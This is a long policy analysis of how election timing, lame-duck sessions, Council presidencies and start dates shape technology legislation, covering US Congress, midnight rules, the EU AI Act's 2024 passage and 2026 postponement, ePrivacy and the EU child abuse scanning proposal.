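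Democrats who narrowly lost re-election moved left and Republicans who did so moved right, by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. They also missed 4.5 percentage points more votes. The shift was larger among members whose past election results suggested they were vulnerable, which fits the explanation that they had been moderating their votes to keep their seats. Defeat did not change how often members voted with their party's whip, the leader responsible for party discipline. The lower party unity that Koopman and colleagues found may therefore come from the kind of bills leaders bring up in December, such as bipartisan spending deals that divide both parties.

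The earlier research that Schönenberger reviews usually found no change in voting after members announced their retirement. Members choose to retire, however, and may change their behavior before announcing the decision. His comparison avoids that problem, but its result applies to members in competitive districts, not to the many who retire from safe ones.

These effects are small and could help or hurt a technology bill. A defeated moderate who returns to a more partisan position could be less likely to support a compromise and more likely to support a strict bill from their own side. Most sessions also have few defeated members. Schönenberger's sample contains 55 defeated representatives in 2010 but only 4 in 2016. Departing members could decide a close vote in a year like 2010, but in most years the leaders' choice of which bills to bring to the floor probably matters more.

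### Lawmaking before the election

Congress is known for getting little done in the months before an election. The Wilson Center's *Lame Ducks Seldom Become Mighty Ducks* attributes the growth of lame-duck sessions partly to members avoiding difficult votes that campaign opponents could use against them. Wallner and Winfree (2016), in *The Implications of Regular Lame-Duck Sessions in Congress for Representative Government*, give 2016 as an example. By September 1 of that year, Congress had completed no regular spending bills for the year ahead, and nearly a third of the laws it had passed dealt with relatively minor matters.

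Controversial bills can pass quickly after an election. In 1994, a bill to carry out a world trade agreement had strong support in both chambers, but opponents blocked a Senate vote on it. Congress returned after the election to consider that bill alone and passed it in three days.

The number of laws doesn't appear to fall in election years, however. In the 2023–24 Congress, Roll Call counted 34 laws in all of 2023, which leaves 72 for the part of 2024 before the election. The fight over the House speakership makes 2023 a low baseline, but more bills are also ready to pass in a Congress's second year. Congress may well pass more laws in an election year while postponing the most contentious ones.

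David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that Congress passed more important laws in the first two years of a president's term than in the last two. Both halves include a congressional election, so the difference can't be due to election years themselves. A new president's agenda and early political strength are more likely causes. An AI safety bill introduced in a president's third year could therefore be less likely to pass than the same bill introduced in the first, even though Congress would have a full two-year session to consider it in either case.

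### Whether late lawmaking is legitimate

Some critics think Congress shouldn't pass major laws in lame-duck sessions. Wallner and Winfree, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argue that voters can control their representatives only if those representatives will face them again and voters can tell who was responsible for a law. Defeated and retiring members won't face voters again, and voters have to wait two years to punish anyone who returns. Rushed packages in December also make it harder to tell who was responsible. LegBranch's *Lame ducks and congressional accountability* (2018) objects in particular to leaders who deliberately hold back controversial bills until voters can no longer react.

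The usual reply is that most members in a lame-duck session have just won an election. Koopman and colleagues report that since 1962 only 6% of representatives and 13% of senators who sought another term have lost. Members also keep their full powers until January 3. According to a summary by Georgetown Law, the legal scholar Edward Larson concluded in 2012 that the Twentieth Amendment doesn't prohibit lawmaking in lame-duck sessions. Before the busy 2010 session, the congressional scholar Norman Ornstein predicted that it would be "just more of the same, like its predecessors".

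This reply to critics is weaker in years when more members are leaving. By Nagle's count, the 2010 session included 57 members who had lost a general or primary election and 48 who were retiring, together nearly a fifth of Congress. Schönenberger's results also support the critics' premise, since members did vote differently once they no longer needed to win over voters. But the change was only 5% of the length of his scale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defeated members abandon their constituents entirely.

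The critics' case is stronger against deliberate delay than against late votes in general. At the election, voters can judge their representatives on a bill that has already had hearings and recorded votes in both chambers, even if the final text passes in December, but not on a provision that first appears in a year-end package. Sponsors of a technology bill can therefore answer much of the objection by getting a public vote before November. Reynolds and Hanson's interviews suggest that leaders are also more willing to attach a measure to a year-end package if members already know it.

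### When control is about to change

*The Lame Duck Congress*, a University of Maryland dissertation, argues that a party about to lose power has an incentive to pass more significant laws before it does, particularly when one party's control of the whole government is ending. Its statistical model used data from 1877 to 1995 and predicted the output of later sessions with some accuracy. The Wilson Center gives 2010 as the standard example. In the weeks after Democrats lost the House, Congress passed a food safety law, repealed the ban on openly gay soldiers and extended tax cuts, and the Senate approved an arms treaty with Russia.

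A party that expects to gain power has an incentive to wait. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2010* (2011), Congress sometimes left major matters to its successor, especially when the same party was about to have a larger majority.

Before 1933, a majority party that had lost the election sometimes helped pass bills that most of its own members opposed. Jenkins and Nokken call this a "strategic roll". Leaders who normally kept such bills off the floor let them come to a vote to limit their losses, presumably because the next majority would have passed something they liked even less.

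The incoming party can often block a deal, so these incentives don't guarantee one. Suppose the parties are negotiating how strict an AI law should be, from 0 to 10. The outgoing party wants 10, the incoming party wants 0, and both expect the next Congress to settle on 3. The outgoing party gains only from an agreement above 3 and the incoming party only from one below 3, so no agreement is better for both than waiting. Suppose instead that the law is attached to a funding bill, and that each party considers a government shutdown as bad as losing two points. The outgoing party will then accept anything above 1 and the incoming party anything below 5, so both would accept any deal between 1 and 5. In this example, the approaching change of control doesn't produce an agreement until delay hurts both sides.

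Lawmakers can miss a deadline even when doing so shuts down part of the government, as they did in the 2018 session. In December, Republicans, who were about to lose the House, added $5.7 billion for border barriers to a funding bill. The Senate lacked the 60 votes to end debate on it. Funding lapsed, and the partial shutdown lasted 34 full days, well into the new Congress.

Congress has to deal with spending bills every year, so we can use them to compare sessions. The table uses counts from the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Measures for Fiscal Years Coinciding with Lame Duck Sessions* (2026) and also shows what each election changed.

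| Election | Change of control | Regular spending bills enacted in the session | Left to the next Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | None | 9 | 0 |
| 2006 | House and Senate to Democrats | 0 | 9 |
| 2008 | Presidency to Democrats | 0 | 9 |
| 2010 | House to Republicans | 0 | 12 |
| 2012 | None | 0 | 12 |
| 2014 | Senate to Republicans | 11 | 1 |
| 2016 | Presidency to Republicans | 0 | 11 |
| 2018 | House to Democrats | 0 | 7 |
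| 2020 | Presidency to Democrats, Senate undecided until January | 12 | 0 |
| 2022 | House to Republicans | 12 | 0 |
| 2024 | Presidency and Senate to Republicans | 0 | 12 |

Congress finished all or nearly all of its remaining spending bills in four of the 11 sessions. It did so after two of the five midterms in which a chamber changed hands and after one of the two elections that left party control unchanged, so a coming change in Congress doesn't predict much. A new president may matter more. In 2008, 2016 and 2024, the president-elect's party already held at least one chamber, and Congress left every unfinished spending bill until the new president had taken office. The president-elect's party also held at least one chamber in 2020, but Congress finished all 12 bills that year, during the pandemic. Eleven sessions are too few to settle the question, and spending bills are unusual because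 stopgap funding makes them easy to postpone.

Congress passed no full-year spending package in seven of these 11 sessions. The annual defense act has been more dependable, passing in seven of the eight sessions from 2010 to 2024. Sponsors who plan to attach a bill to a December spending package therefore run a serious risk that no package will pass, particularly when a new president is about to take office.

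### Rules issued in a president's last months

A president who has lost the cooperation of Congress, or is about to leave office, can still act through federal agencies. Agencies often rush to finish regulations before a new administration takes office, and critics call these midnight rules. *Grounding the Lame Duck*, a law journal note, argues for a law or constitutional amendment to allow review of actions taken after an election. Congress already has a similar but narrower power to review regulations.

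Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new agency rule by passing a joint resolution, which senators can't filibuster. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. If an agency submits a rule during roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a new period to cancel it. The cut-off usually falls in the summer of an election year. Once Congress has canceled a rule, the agency can't issue substantially the same rule again unless a new law permits it.

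The act works mainly when control of the presidency changes, because presidents rarely sign resolutions canceling their own agencies' rules. Congress had used it successfully only once before 2017. That year, a Republican Congress and President Trump canceled more than a dozen rules from the end of the Obama administration. One of them, which the Federal Communications Commission had adopted in October 2016, required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive data such as their browsing history. Trump signed the resolution canceling it in April 2017, and the act's ban on similar rules kept the commission from simply reissuing it under a later president.

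During the lame-duck session in November 2016, the House voted 240 to 179 for the Midnight Rules Relief Act, which would have let Congress use a single resolution to cancel many rules issued late in a president's term. The bill did not become law.

A new administration can also withdraw a late rule without Congress, as happened with the Biden administration's main rule on AI chip exports. The Commerce Department released that rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with broad exceptions for 18 allies and partners, and limited the computing power that most other countries could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed AI models.

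Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. This did not require a vote in Congress. Export controls are also exempt from the public comment procedure required for most regulations, so the department could issue the rule quickly in January and abandon it quickly in May. The four-month compliance period was meant to give companies time to prepare, but it also allowed the new administration to withdraw the rule before its main requirements took effect.

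Most regulations are harder to undo once they are outside the period for congressional review, because the agency has to propose a repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. An AI safety rule that an agency completes in the spring of an election year is therefore considerably better protected than one it completes after the election. A statute passed in December is better protected than either, because repealing it takes a new act of Congress, which senators who oppose the repeal can usually filibuster.

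## The EU AI Act: passed before an election, reopened before a deadline

Even an adopted law can be changed before its duties begin. The EU adopted its AI Act in May 2024, less than three weeks before a European election, and its main rules for high-risk AI were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law came into force six days before that date and postponed them.

The Act regulates AI according to the harm it could do. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. Others are high-risk because they are safety components in products, such as medical devices or lifts, that the safety laws listed in Annex I already cover.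 A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

### Seven presidencies in three years

The Commission proposed the Act on April 21, 2021, and the Council gave its final approval on May 21, 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The process took 37 months, compared with an average of 21 for files that become law. Seven governments chaired the Council in that time. Portugal had ten weeks left as chair when the Commission made the proposal, so the detailed work began under Slovenia.

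The Commission's proposal tied most duties to a system's intended purpose, which left a gap because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Slovenia's draft compromise of November 2021 suggested leaving such systems out of the high-risk rules unless someone adapted them to a high-risk use. France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, instead proposed that developers of general-purpose systems meet some of the high-risk requirements. Czechia then won enough governments' support for a version that kept the French principle but left the details to a later Commission act. The Council adopted this position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

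Sweden could do little in early 2023 because Parliament had not yet settled its position. Parliament adopted it on June 14, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue took place the same day, about two weeks before Sweden handed over to Spain. Spain had made the Act a priority of its presidency. It held four more trilogues and closed the deal on December 9, 2023. Belgium then had to turn the deal into law before Parliament's last sitting in April. The ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text on February 2, 2024, and Parliament passed it on March 13 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

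The rush at the end therefore had little to do with handovers. Parliament and the Council spent 26 of the 37 months preparing their own positions and only six negotiating with each other.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

By late October 2023, negotiators had broadly agreed on a tiered approach, with light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. On November 10, officials from France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models, and a preparatory meeting ended early.

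The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper a week later. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). The codes would have carried no sanctions, at least at first, according to a listing of Euractiv's coverage in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023). France had reversed the position it took as chair 18 months earlier. In the meantime, the French startup Mistral had begun building general-purpose models, which the German company Aleph Alpha was already doing.

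France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. Their objection to untested norms was reasonable, since nobody in 2023 had an established method for deciding whether a model was dangerous. But a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the law binds only the application, the duties fall on the business least able to carry them out. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accused the three governments of giving in to the technology industry.

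Spain couldn't ignore France, Germany and Italy, because they needed only one more country to block the law. A blocking group in the Council must include at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 47%.

The last trilogue began on December 6 and ran over three days. Spain had three weeks left in the chair, and the February cut-off for finishing trilogues was two months away. The compromise kept the tiers:

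- Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they fall into the stricter tier.
- Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to provoke bad behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.
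- Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Very few models had reached that scale in 2023.

The three governments won a formal role for codes of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. They also won a threshold high enough to spare most developers the stricter duties. But they lost on the main point, because the duties are binding and the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

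### Whether the deadline weakened the Act

Some critics of the final text blame its exceptions on the rush to finish before the election, while others say that rush is why a law passed at all. The table compares what each side wanted with what they agreed.

| Subject | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 51–55) | Some high-risk duties, with details left to a later Commission act | Direct duties for all foundation models | Direct duties for all, with testing and incident reports only for the most powerful |
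| Live facial recognition by police (Article 5) | Ban with exceptions | Complete ban | Ban with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition (Article 5) | No ban | Ban in workplaces, schools, policing and border control | Ban in workplaces and schools |
| Predicting who will commit crimes (Article 5) | No ban | Broad ban | Ban only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | No duty | Duty for nearly all users of high-risk systems | Duty for public bodies and some private services, including credit and insurance |
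| Start of the high-risk duties (Article 113) | After 36 months | After 24 months | After 24 months, or 36 for products |

Parliament made concessions in nearly every row of the table, the largest on policing. The Council also made concessions in every row except facial recognition. Negotiations tend to end between the two opening positions with or without an election, so the table alone can't show that the deadline weakened the Act.

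The negotiations between October and December, as the deadline came closer, are a better test. The tiered approach to general-purpose models survived opposition from the EU's three most populous countries. The police exceptions are more plausibly a result of haste. Parliament's negotiators were defending the model rules and the police bans in the same three days, and they kept most of the model rules but little of the police bans. However, governments had defended police powers since 2021 and might have held out just as firmly with another year to negotiate.

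The election gave members of Parliament and national governments different incentives. In April 2024, The Irish Times' *Last hurrah in Strasbourg for MEPs retiring after elections* described a sense that contentious laws left unfinished would face an uncertain future, because polls pointed to a Parliament further to the right. Members who wanted a strict AI law had reason to accept a weaker one in December 2023, while governments that disliked the rules for AI models had some reason to wait. Those governments settled anyway, which suggests that they valued certainty, or that the codes of practice and the high threshold had given them enough of what they wanted.

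Without a deal, the Act would probably have survived, because the next Parliament would almost certainly have resumed work on it. But it could still have stalled later, as the AI Liability Directive did.

The next Parliament's treatment of the Act is the best available evidence of what a later negotiation would have produced. In March 2026, it voted 569 to 45 to postpone the high-risk duties and loosen the rules for many products. This Parliament seems unlikely to have held out for stricter terms than its predecessor accepted in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 members were reacting to complaints about an existing law, and they left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Still, the election deadline probably did more to save the Act than to weaken it. Parliament may have given up some of its bans on police use of AI to meet the deadline, but doing so also kept the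 whole text away from a less sympathetic majority.

### Duties that depended on missing standards

The Act's original bans applied from February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. Its duties on high-risk uses were to follow in August 2026, and those on high-risk products in August 2027.

Many of the high-risk duties are broad. For example, a provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and manage its data properly. Technical standards turn such phrases into procedures engineers can follow. If a company meets a harmonized standard (one the EU has published in its Official Journal), the authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, the company must work out for itself what the law requires and be ready to prove that it was right.

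Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

The late political deal contributed to the delay in the standards. When the Commission requested them, Parliament had not yet adopted its position, and the final text appeared in July 2024, only nine months before the standards were due. National governments were also late, and many had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act. Legislators had set a fixed date for duties whose practical content depended on bodies they did not control. The Council's 2022 position had allowed 36 months for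 preparation, but even that period would have ended in August 2027, with no guarantee that the standards would be ready.

### The proposal to postpone

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and the duties for high-risk products twelve months after. If the tools were still missing, the duties would have started anyway on December 2, 2027, for uses and August 2, 2028, for products.

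The proposal also contained changes unrelated to the August deadline. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that it would have replaced companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training. Providers that decided their own systems were not high-risk would no longer have had to enter them in a public database. The Commission put the total savings at up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from dropping the training duty, which had applied to companies since February 2025. Postponing the high-risk duties would have saved between €68 million and €204 million.

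These figures are hard to check because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidelines call for one whenever a proposal is likely to have a major impact or involves a choice between policy options. Both conditions seem to apply to a 16-month delay in the Act's central duties.

Business groups wanted the delay, and some wanted a longer one. Two telecommunications associations asked for a full year after the standards were ready. Civil society groups and trade unions opposed reopening the Act at all, and the European consumer organization BEUC objected to most of the changes. The two European data protection authorities accepted that the Act had practical problems but opposed ending the registration and training duties. A disability organization, EDF (2026), argued that the changes weakened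 human rights protections and noted that they came amid pressure from technology companies and foreign diplomacy.

### How Cyprus handled the file

Denmark had only six weeks left in the presidency when the Commission made its proposal, so nearly all the work fell to Cyprus, which took over on January 1, 2026. By March 5, Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* had reported on Cyprus's third draft, which already had fixed dates. The Council agreed its mandate on March 13, ten weeks into the Cypriot presidency, compared with more than 19 months for its position on the original Act. According to a Council statement in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, governments kept most of the Commission's text because of a shared "sense of urgency".

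Parliament was almost as quick. On March 18, its committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full chamber followed on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026).

Both institutions had now chosen December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, the latest dates that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Fixed dates gave companies certainty and took the decision away from the Commission, but they also ruled out an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties on high-risk uses would have begun in June 2027 if the standards had been ready in December 2026.

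The talks collapsed in the early hours of April 29, after 12 hours. According to Conventus Law, the institutions agreed on the delay but disagreed about AI in products that already have safety laws. Annex I lists these laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, the AI Act's duties apply on top of the product law. For those covered by Section B, such as aircraft and cars, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law instead. Parliament wanted to move the Section A laws to Section B, with support from Germany, whose chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted lighter rules for industrial AI.

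Supporters called this an end to double regulation. DigitalEurope, an industry association, said it could avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary costs. In *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, Bracy reports that Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the original Act, warned that the change would split one framework into "twelve separate compliance logics". In *AI Act Omnibus*, Casovan reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of the standards committee, feared that structural changes would undo years of work on the standards. If he was right, the bill could have further delayed the standards, even though it was meant to make up for their lateness.

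The negotiators had about three months until August 2 and two until Cyprus handed over to Ireland. They needed only one more week. They reached a deal in the night of May 6–7, and the formal steps followed quickly:

- The governments' ambassadors confirmed the text on May 13, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026).
- Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.
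- The Council adopted it on June 29, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records, on the second-to-last day of Cyprus's presidency.
- The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on July 8, with an Irish minister now signing for the Council. The Official Journal published it on July 24, and it came into force on July 27.

Support in Parliament fell from 89% of votes cast in March to 65% in June, almost entirely because more members abstained. Many members evidently disliked the deal but didn't want to defeat it. Rejecting it in mid-June would have left the old deadline in place, less than seven weeks away.

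The law entered into force 250 days after it was proposed. Laws normally take effect 20 days after publication, but this one was published only nine days before the August 2 deadline, so legislators made it effective on the third day after publication.

### What they traded

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave each side part of what it had asked for. Parliament and Germany got the machinery law, one of the twelve product laws, moved to Section B. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. The other eleven laws stay in Section A, but the Commission has until August 2027 to identify where they already give equal protection. It can then limit the Act's duties for those products.

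Critics of the original proposal won back some protections. Companies must still register systems they judged not to be high-risk, but with less information. They may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only where strictly necessary. The duty to train staff survived in a softer form. Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

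Legislators also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The ban covers systems made to produce such material and those whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against it. It took effect on December 2, 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the bill. A separate bill would probably have taken much longer, because most EU legislation moves slowly.

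These are the dates that now apply:

| Date | What starts | Change made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Original bans | None |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | None |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including the marking of AI-generated content by new systems | None |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material, and marking duty for older systems | New ban, and four extra months for older systems |
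| August 2, 2027 | At least one official test environment for AI in each country | One year later |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses | 16 months later |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk products | One year later |
| August 2, 2030 | Duties on older high-risk systems that public authorities use | None |

The legislators mostly postponed the high-risk duties rather than rewriting them, but the delay also weakened the law for some products. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The amending law clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells one unit of a hiring system before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Unchanged systems that first go on sale in the extra 16 months therefore escape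 duties they would have faced under the old date. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, criticizes the amendments for doing too little to ease the Act's demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive. She sees the changes as mostly cosmetic and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and policing are largely the same as before, but her description is less accurate for machinery, because most of the Act no longer applies to it directly.

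### Why an approaching date favors delay

The AI Act's effective date helped its opponents because almost nobody was ready for it. Companies had no standards to follow, and several governments had no authority in place to enforce the rules. The Act's supporters had to choose between a later start and a disorderly one that might have discredited the law. An effective date should help a law's supporters, because legislators' inaction no longer benefits opponents once the law has passed. Its duties begin unless opponents can find a majority to stop them.

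A company that expects a delay has less reason to spend money on compliance, and if enough companies wait, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for the delay. Some companies had already been counting on an extension, and after the talks failed in April, Casovan asked whether they should stop doing so and treat the August date as real. Companies that had prepared on time were at a disadvantage, and the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak complained in April that firms which "did their homework" now faced chaos.

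Once nearly everyone wanted the postponement, the omnibus became the closest thing the EU has to a must-pass bill, and negotiators could attach other measures to it. Germany and its allies in Parliament could hold out for industry exemptions because their opponents also feared missing August 2. Their leverage was limited, since German manufacturers would also have suffered if the talks had failed for good. An exemption for one product law out of twelve is about what one would expect when both sides have a lot to lose. The same deadline pressure helped people who wanted stricter rules to win a ban on sexual deepfakes.

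Legislators could have passed a one-page bill that changed only the dates, which would have removed the time pressure and left the staff training, registration and machinery rules for an ordinary negotiation. The Commission instead combined the delay and these rules in one proposal, and after March neither Parliament nor the Council had much reason to split it, since each wanted something besides the delay.

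The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed that year. They had applied since August 2025, so there was no approaching start date to move. They also did not depend on standards from CEN and CENELEC. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models, and it pointed providers to a code of practice instead. Following the code doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonized standard would, but it does give the company guidance. Codes, which France, Germany and Italy had proposed as a substitute for binding rules, may therefore have helped protect the binding rules from delay.

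The new dates, like the old ones, are fixed even though most of the standards are still missing. If a second postponement of the duties on high-risk uses also took 250 days, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027. Supporters of the Act who want to keep the December date therefore need most of the standards finished, or an official substitute in place, within the next few months.

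## EU files that passed through many presidencies: ePrivacy and child sexual abuse material

The AI Act went through seven presidencies and became law. The ePrivacy Regulation, a proposal on the confidentiality of electronic communications, went through 18 before the Commission withdrew it in 2025, and a proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material online is now in its tenth. A proposal that governments can't agree on will outlast many presidencies even if every chair does its job well, so these counts alone don't show that handovers caused the delays.

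### Four years to a Council position on ePrivacy

The Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation on January 10, 2017, to replace a 2002 directive. It would have extended phone companies' confidentiality rules to internet calls and web-based email, and limited the use of cookies and of metadata, such as who contacted whom and from where. According to IAPP's *Europe seeks a way out of the data retention pickle*, the Commission meant the regulation to take effect together with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which applied from May 2018.

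Parliament settled its position in nine months, while the Council took 49. Successive presidencies described the negotiations in the Council of the EU's progress reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020, all titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

| Presidency | Main changes to the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malta and Estonia, 2017 | First examination | Progress reports |
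| Bulgaria, early 2018 | More uses of metadata without consent, weaker duties on privacy settings | Progress report |
| Austria, late 2018 | No duties on privacy settings | Progress report |
| Romania, early 2019 | More freedom for governments in choosing supervisors | Progress report |
| Finland, late 2019 | New compromise on the whole text | Governments refused it |
| Croatia, early 2020 | "Legitimate interest" as a ground for using metadata and cookies | Pandemic halted the work |
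| Germany, late 2020 | Removed Croatia's new ground and the data retention rules | Mixed reactions |
| Portugal, early 2021 | Restored data retention and some further uses of metadata | Council position on February 10, 2021 |

Most Council presidencies kept working on the ePrivacy proposal. The working party discussed it eight times under Bulgaria, nine times under Romania and, as the Finnish government told the Council of the EU, ten times under Finland. Austria, the exception, stopped trying to reach an agreement in November 2018, according to Agence Europe's *ePrivacy, Austrian Presidency of Council backtracks on confidentiality of electronic communications*.

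Successive presidencies kept changing the rules on when a company may use metadata without the user's consent. Croatia's draft allowed it if the company's legitimate interest outweighed the user's, a ground borrowed from the GDPR. National Law Review's *EU Council Presidency Releases Progress Report* identifies this as the most important change in the Croatian draft. Six months later, Germany removed this ground and listed the permitted uses instead. Most governments welcomed the removal, but some found the new text too restrictive, and several wanted to return to the Finnish draft. Portugal's draft again let companies use metadata for a new purpose compatible with the original one, with safeguards, as the Council of the EU's *Confidentiality of electronic communications* (2021) explains.

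Data retention was harder to settle. Many governments require phone and internet companies to store metadata in case the police need it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against blanket storage in 2014 and 2016, and governments wanted the new regulation to leave room for data retention laws. Germany deleted those provisions after further judgments in October 2020. Many governments objected, and the final mandate allowed targeted retention to fight crime, according to Petitjean's *EU Council gives green light to draft regulation*.

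Parliament wanted companies to erase metadata as soon as they no longer needed it to provide the service. Its negotiations with the Council began in May 2021 and stalled, largely over this question. In March 2022 France asked other governments for a revised mandate because agreement on two chapters seemed possible, according to documents published by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. A year later Parliament's lead negotiator, Birgit Sippel, was asking Sweden to give the file attention, according to IAPP's *MEP urges Council of the European Union to resume ePrivacy Regulation work* (2023).

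The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. According to heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*, the Commission expected no agreement and considered the text out of date. *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, blames pressure from advertising technology and telecommunications companies and from some governments. These explanations are compatible, because companies could stop the regulation by keeping the governments and Parliament from agreeing, and eight years of delay helped make the text out of date.

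### Five attempts at a scanning law

Governments had also argued in the ePrivacy talks about searching messages for images of child abuse, and this dispute led to a separate law. In December 2020 the old ePrivacy Directive began to cover messaging and webmail, so companies that voluntarily searched private messages for such images risked breaking it. The Commission proposed a temporary exemption, and Germany removed the article on abuse imagery from its ePrivacy draft. The exemption became law in July 2021 with an expiry date in August 2024, which legislators later extended to April 3, 2026.

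In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that went much further. It would have let authorities issue "detection orders" requiring a service to search for known abuse images, new ones and attempts to groom children. The orders could have covered services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. To comply, such a service would have had to check messages on the user's device before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. Parliament rejected this in November 2023, accepting orders only against particular users or groups under suspicion and excluding end-to-end encrypted messages.

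The Council had a large camp in favor of mandatory scanning and a smaller one, usually including Germany, that objected to weakening encryption. Five presidencies in a row tried to find a text that both could accept:

- Spain planned a vote for the autumn of 2023 and took it off the agenda when it could not find a majority.
- Belgium proposed asking users to consent to scanning of the images, videos and links they sent. Anyone who refused could still have sent text. It called off a vote on June 20, 2024.
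- Hungary limited the orders to known material. A planned agreement fell through in October 2024 after the Netherlands declined to support it, and ministers were still divided in December.
- Poland, which opposed mandatory scanning, removed the orders in early 2025. Most governments still wanted them, so this draft failed too.
- Denmark restored mandatory scanning in July 2025 and planned a vote for October 14. Germany announced its opposition the week before, and Denmark canceled the vote. It then dropped the orders, and governments agreed on a position on November 26.

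The Council's position would make voluntary scanning permanent. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who say the position would still pressure companies to scan, because the law would treat services differently depending on whether they did.

### The arguments for and against scanning

People who exchange abuse images in private have no reason to report each other, and the children in the images usually can't. Police can't get an order against a suspect they don't know about, so general scanning can find offenders whom targeted searches would miss. The Council therefore insists that the permanent law must not lead to fewer detections than today's voluntary scanning. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images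 from the internet, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement. The Children's Rights Alliance also wants permanent rules, but asked Ireland to balance them with privacy, according to *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* (Murphy, 2026).

Opponents answer that nearly everyone whose messages a company scans is innocent. Client-side scanning would also end the guarantee that only the sender and recipient can see a message, and a later government could extend the scanning to other content.

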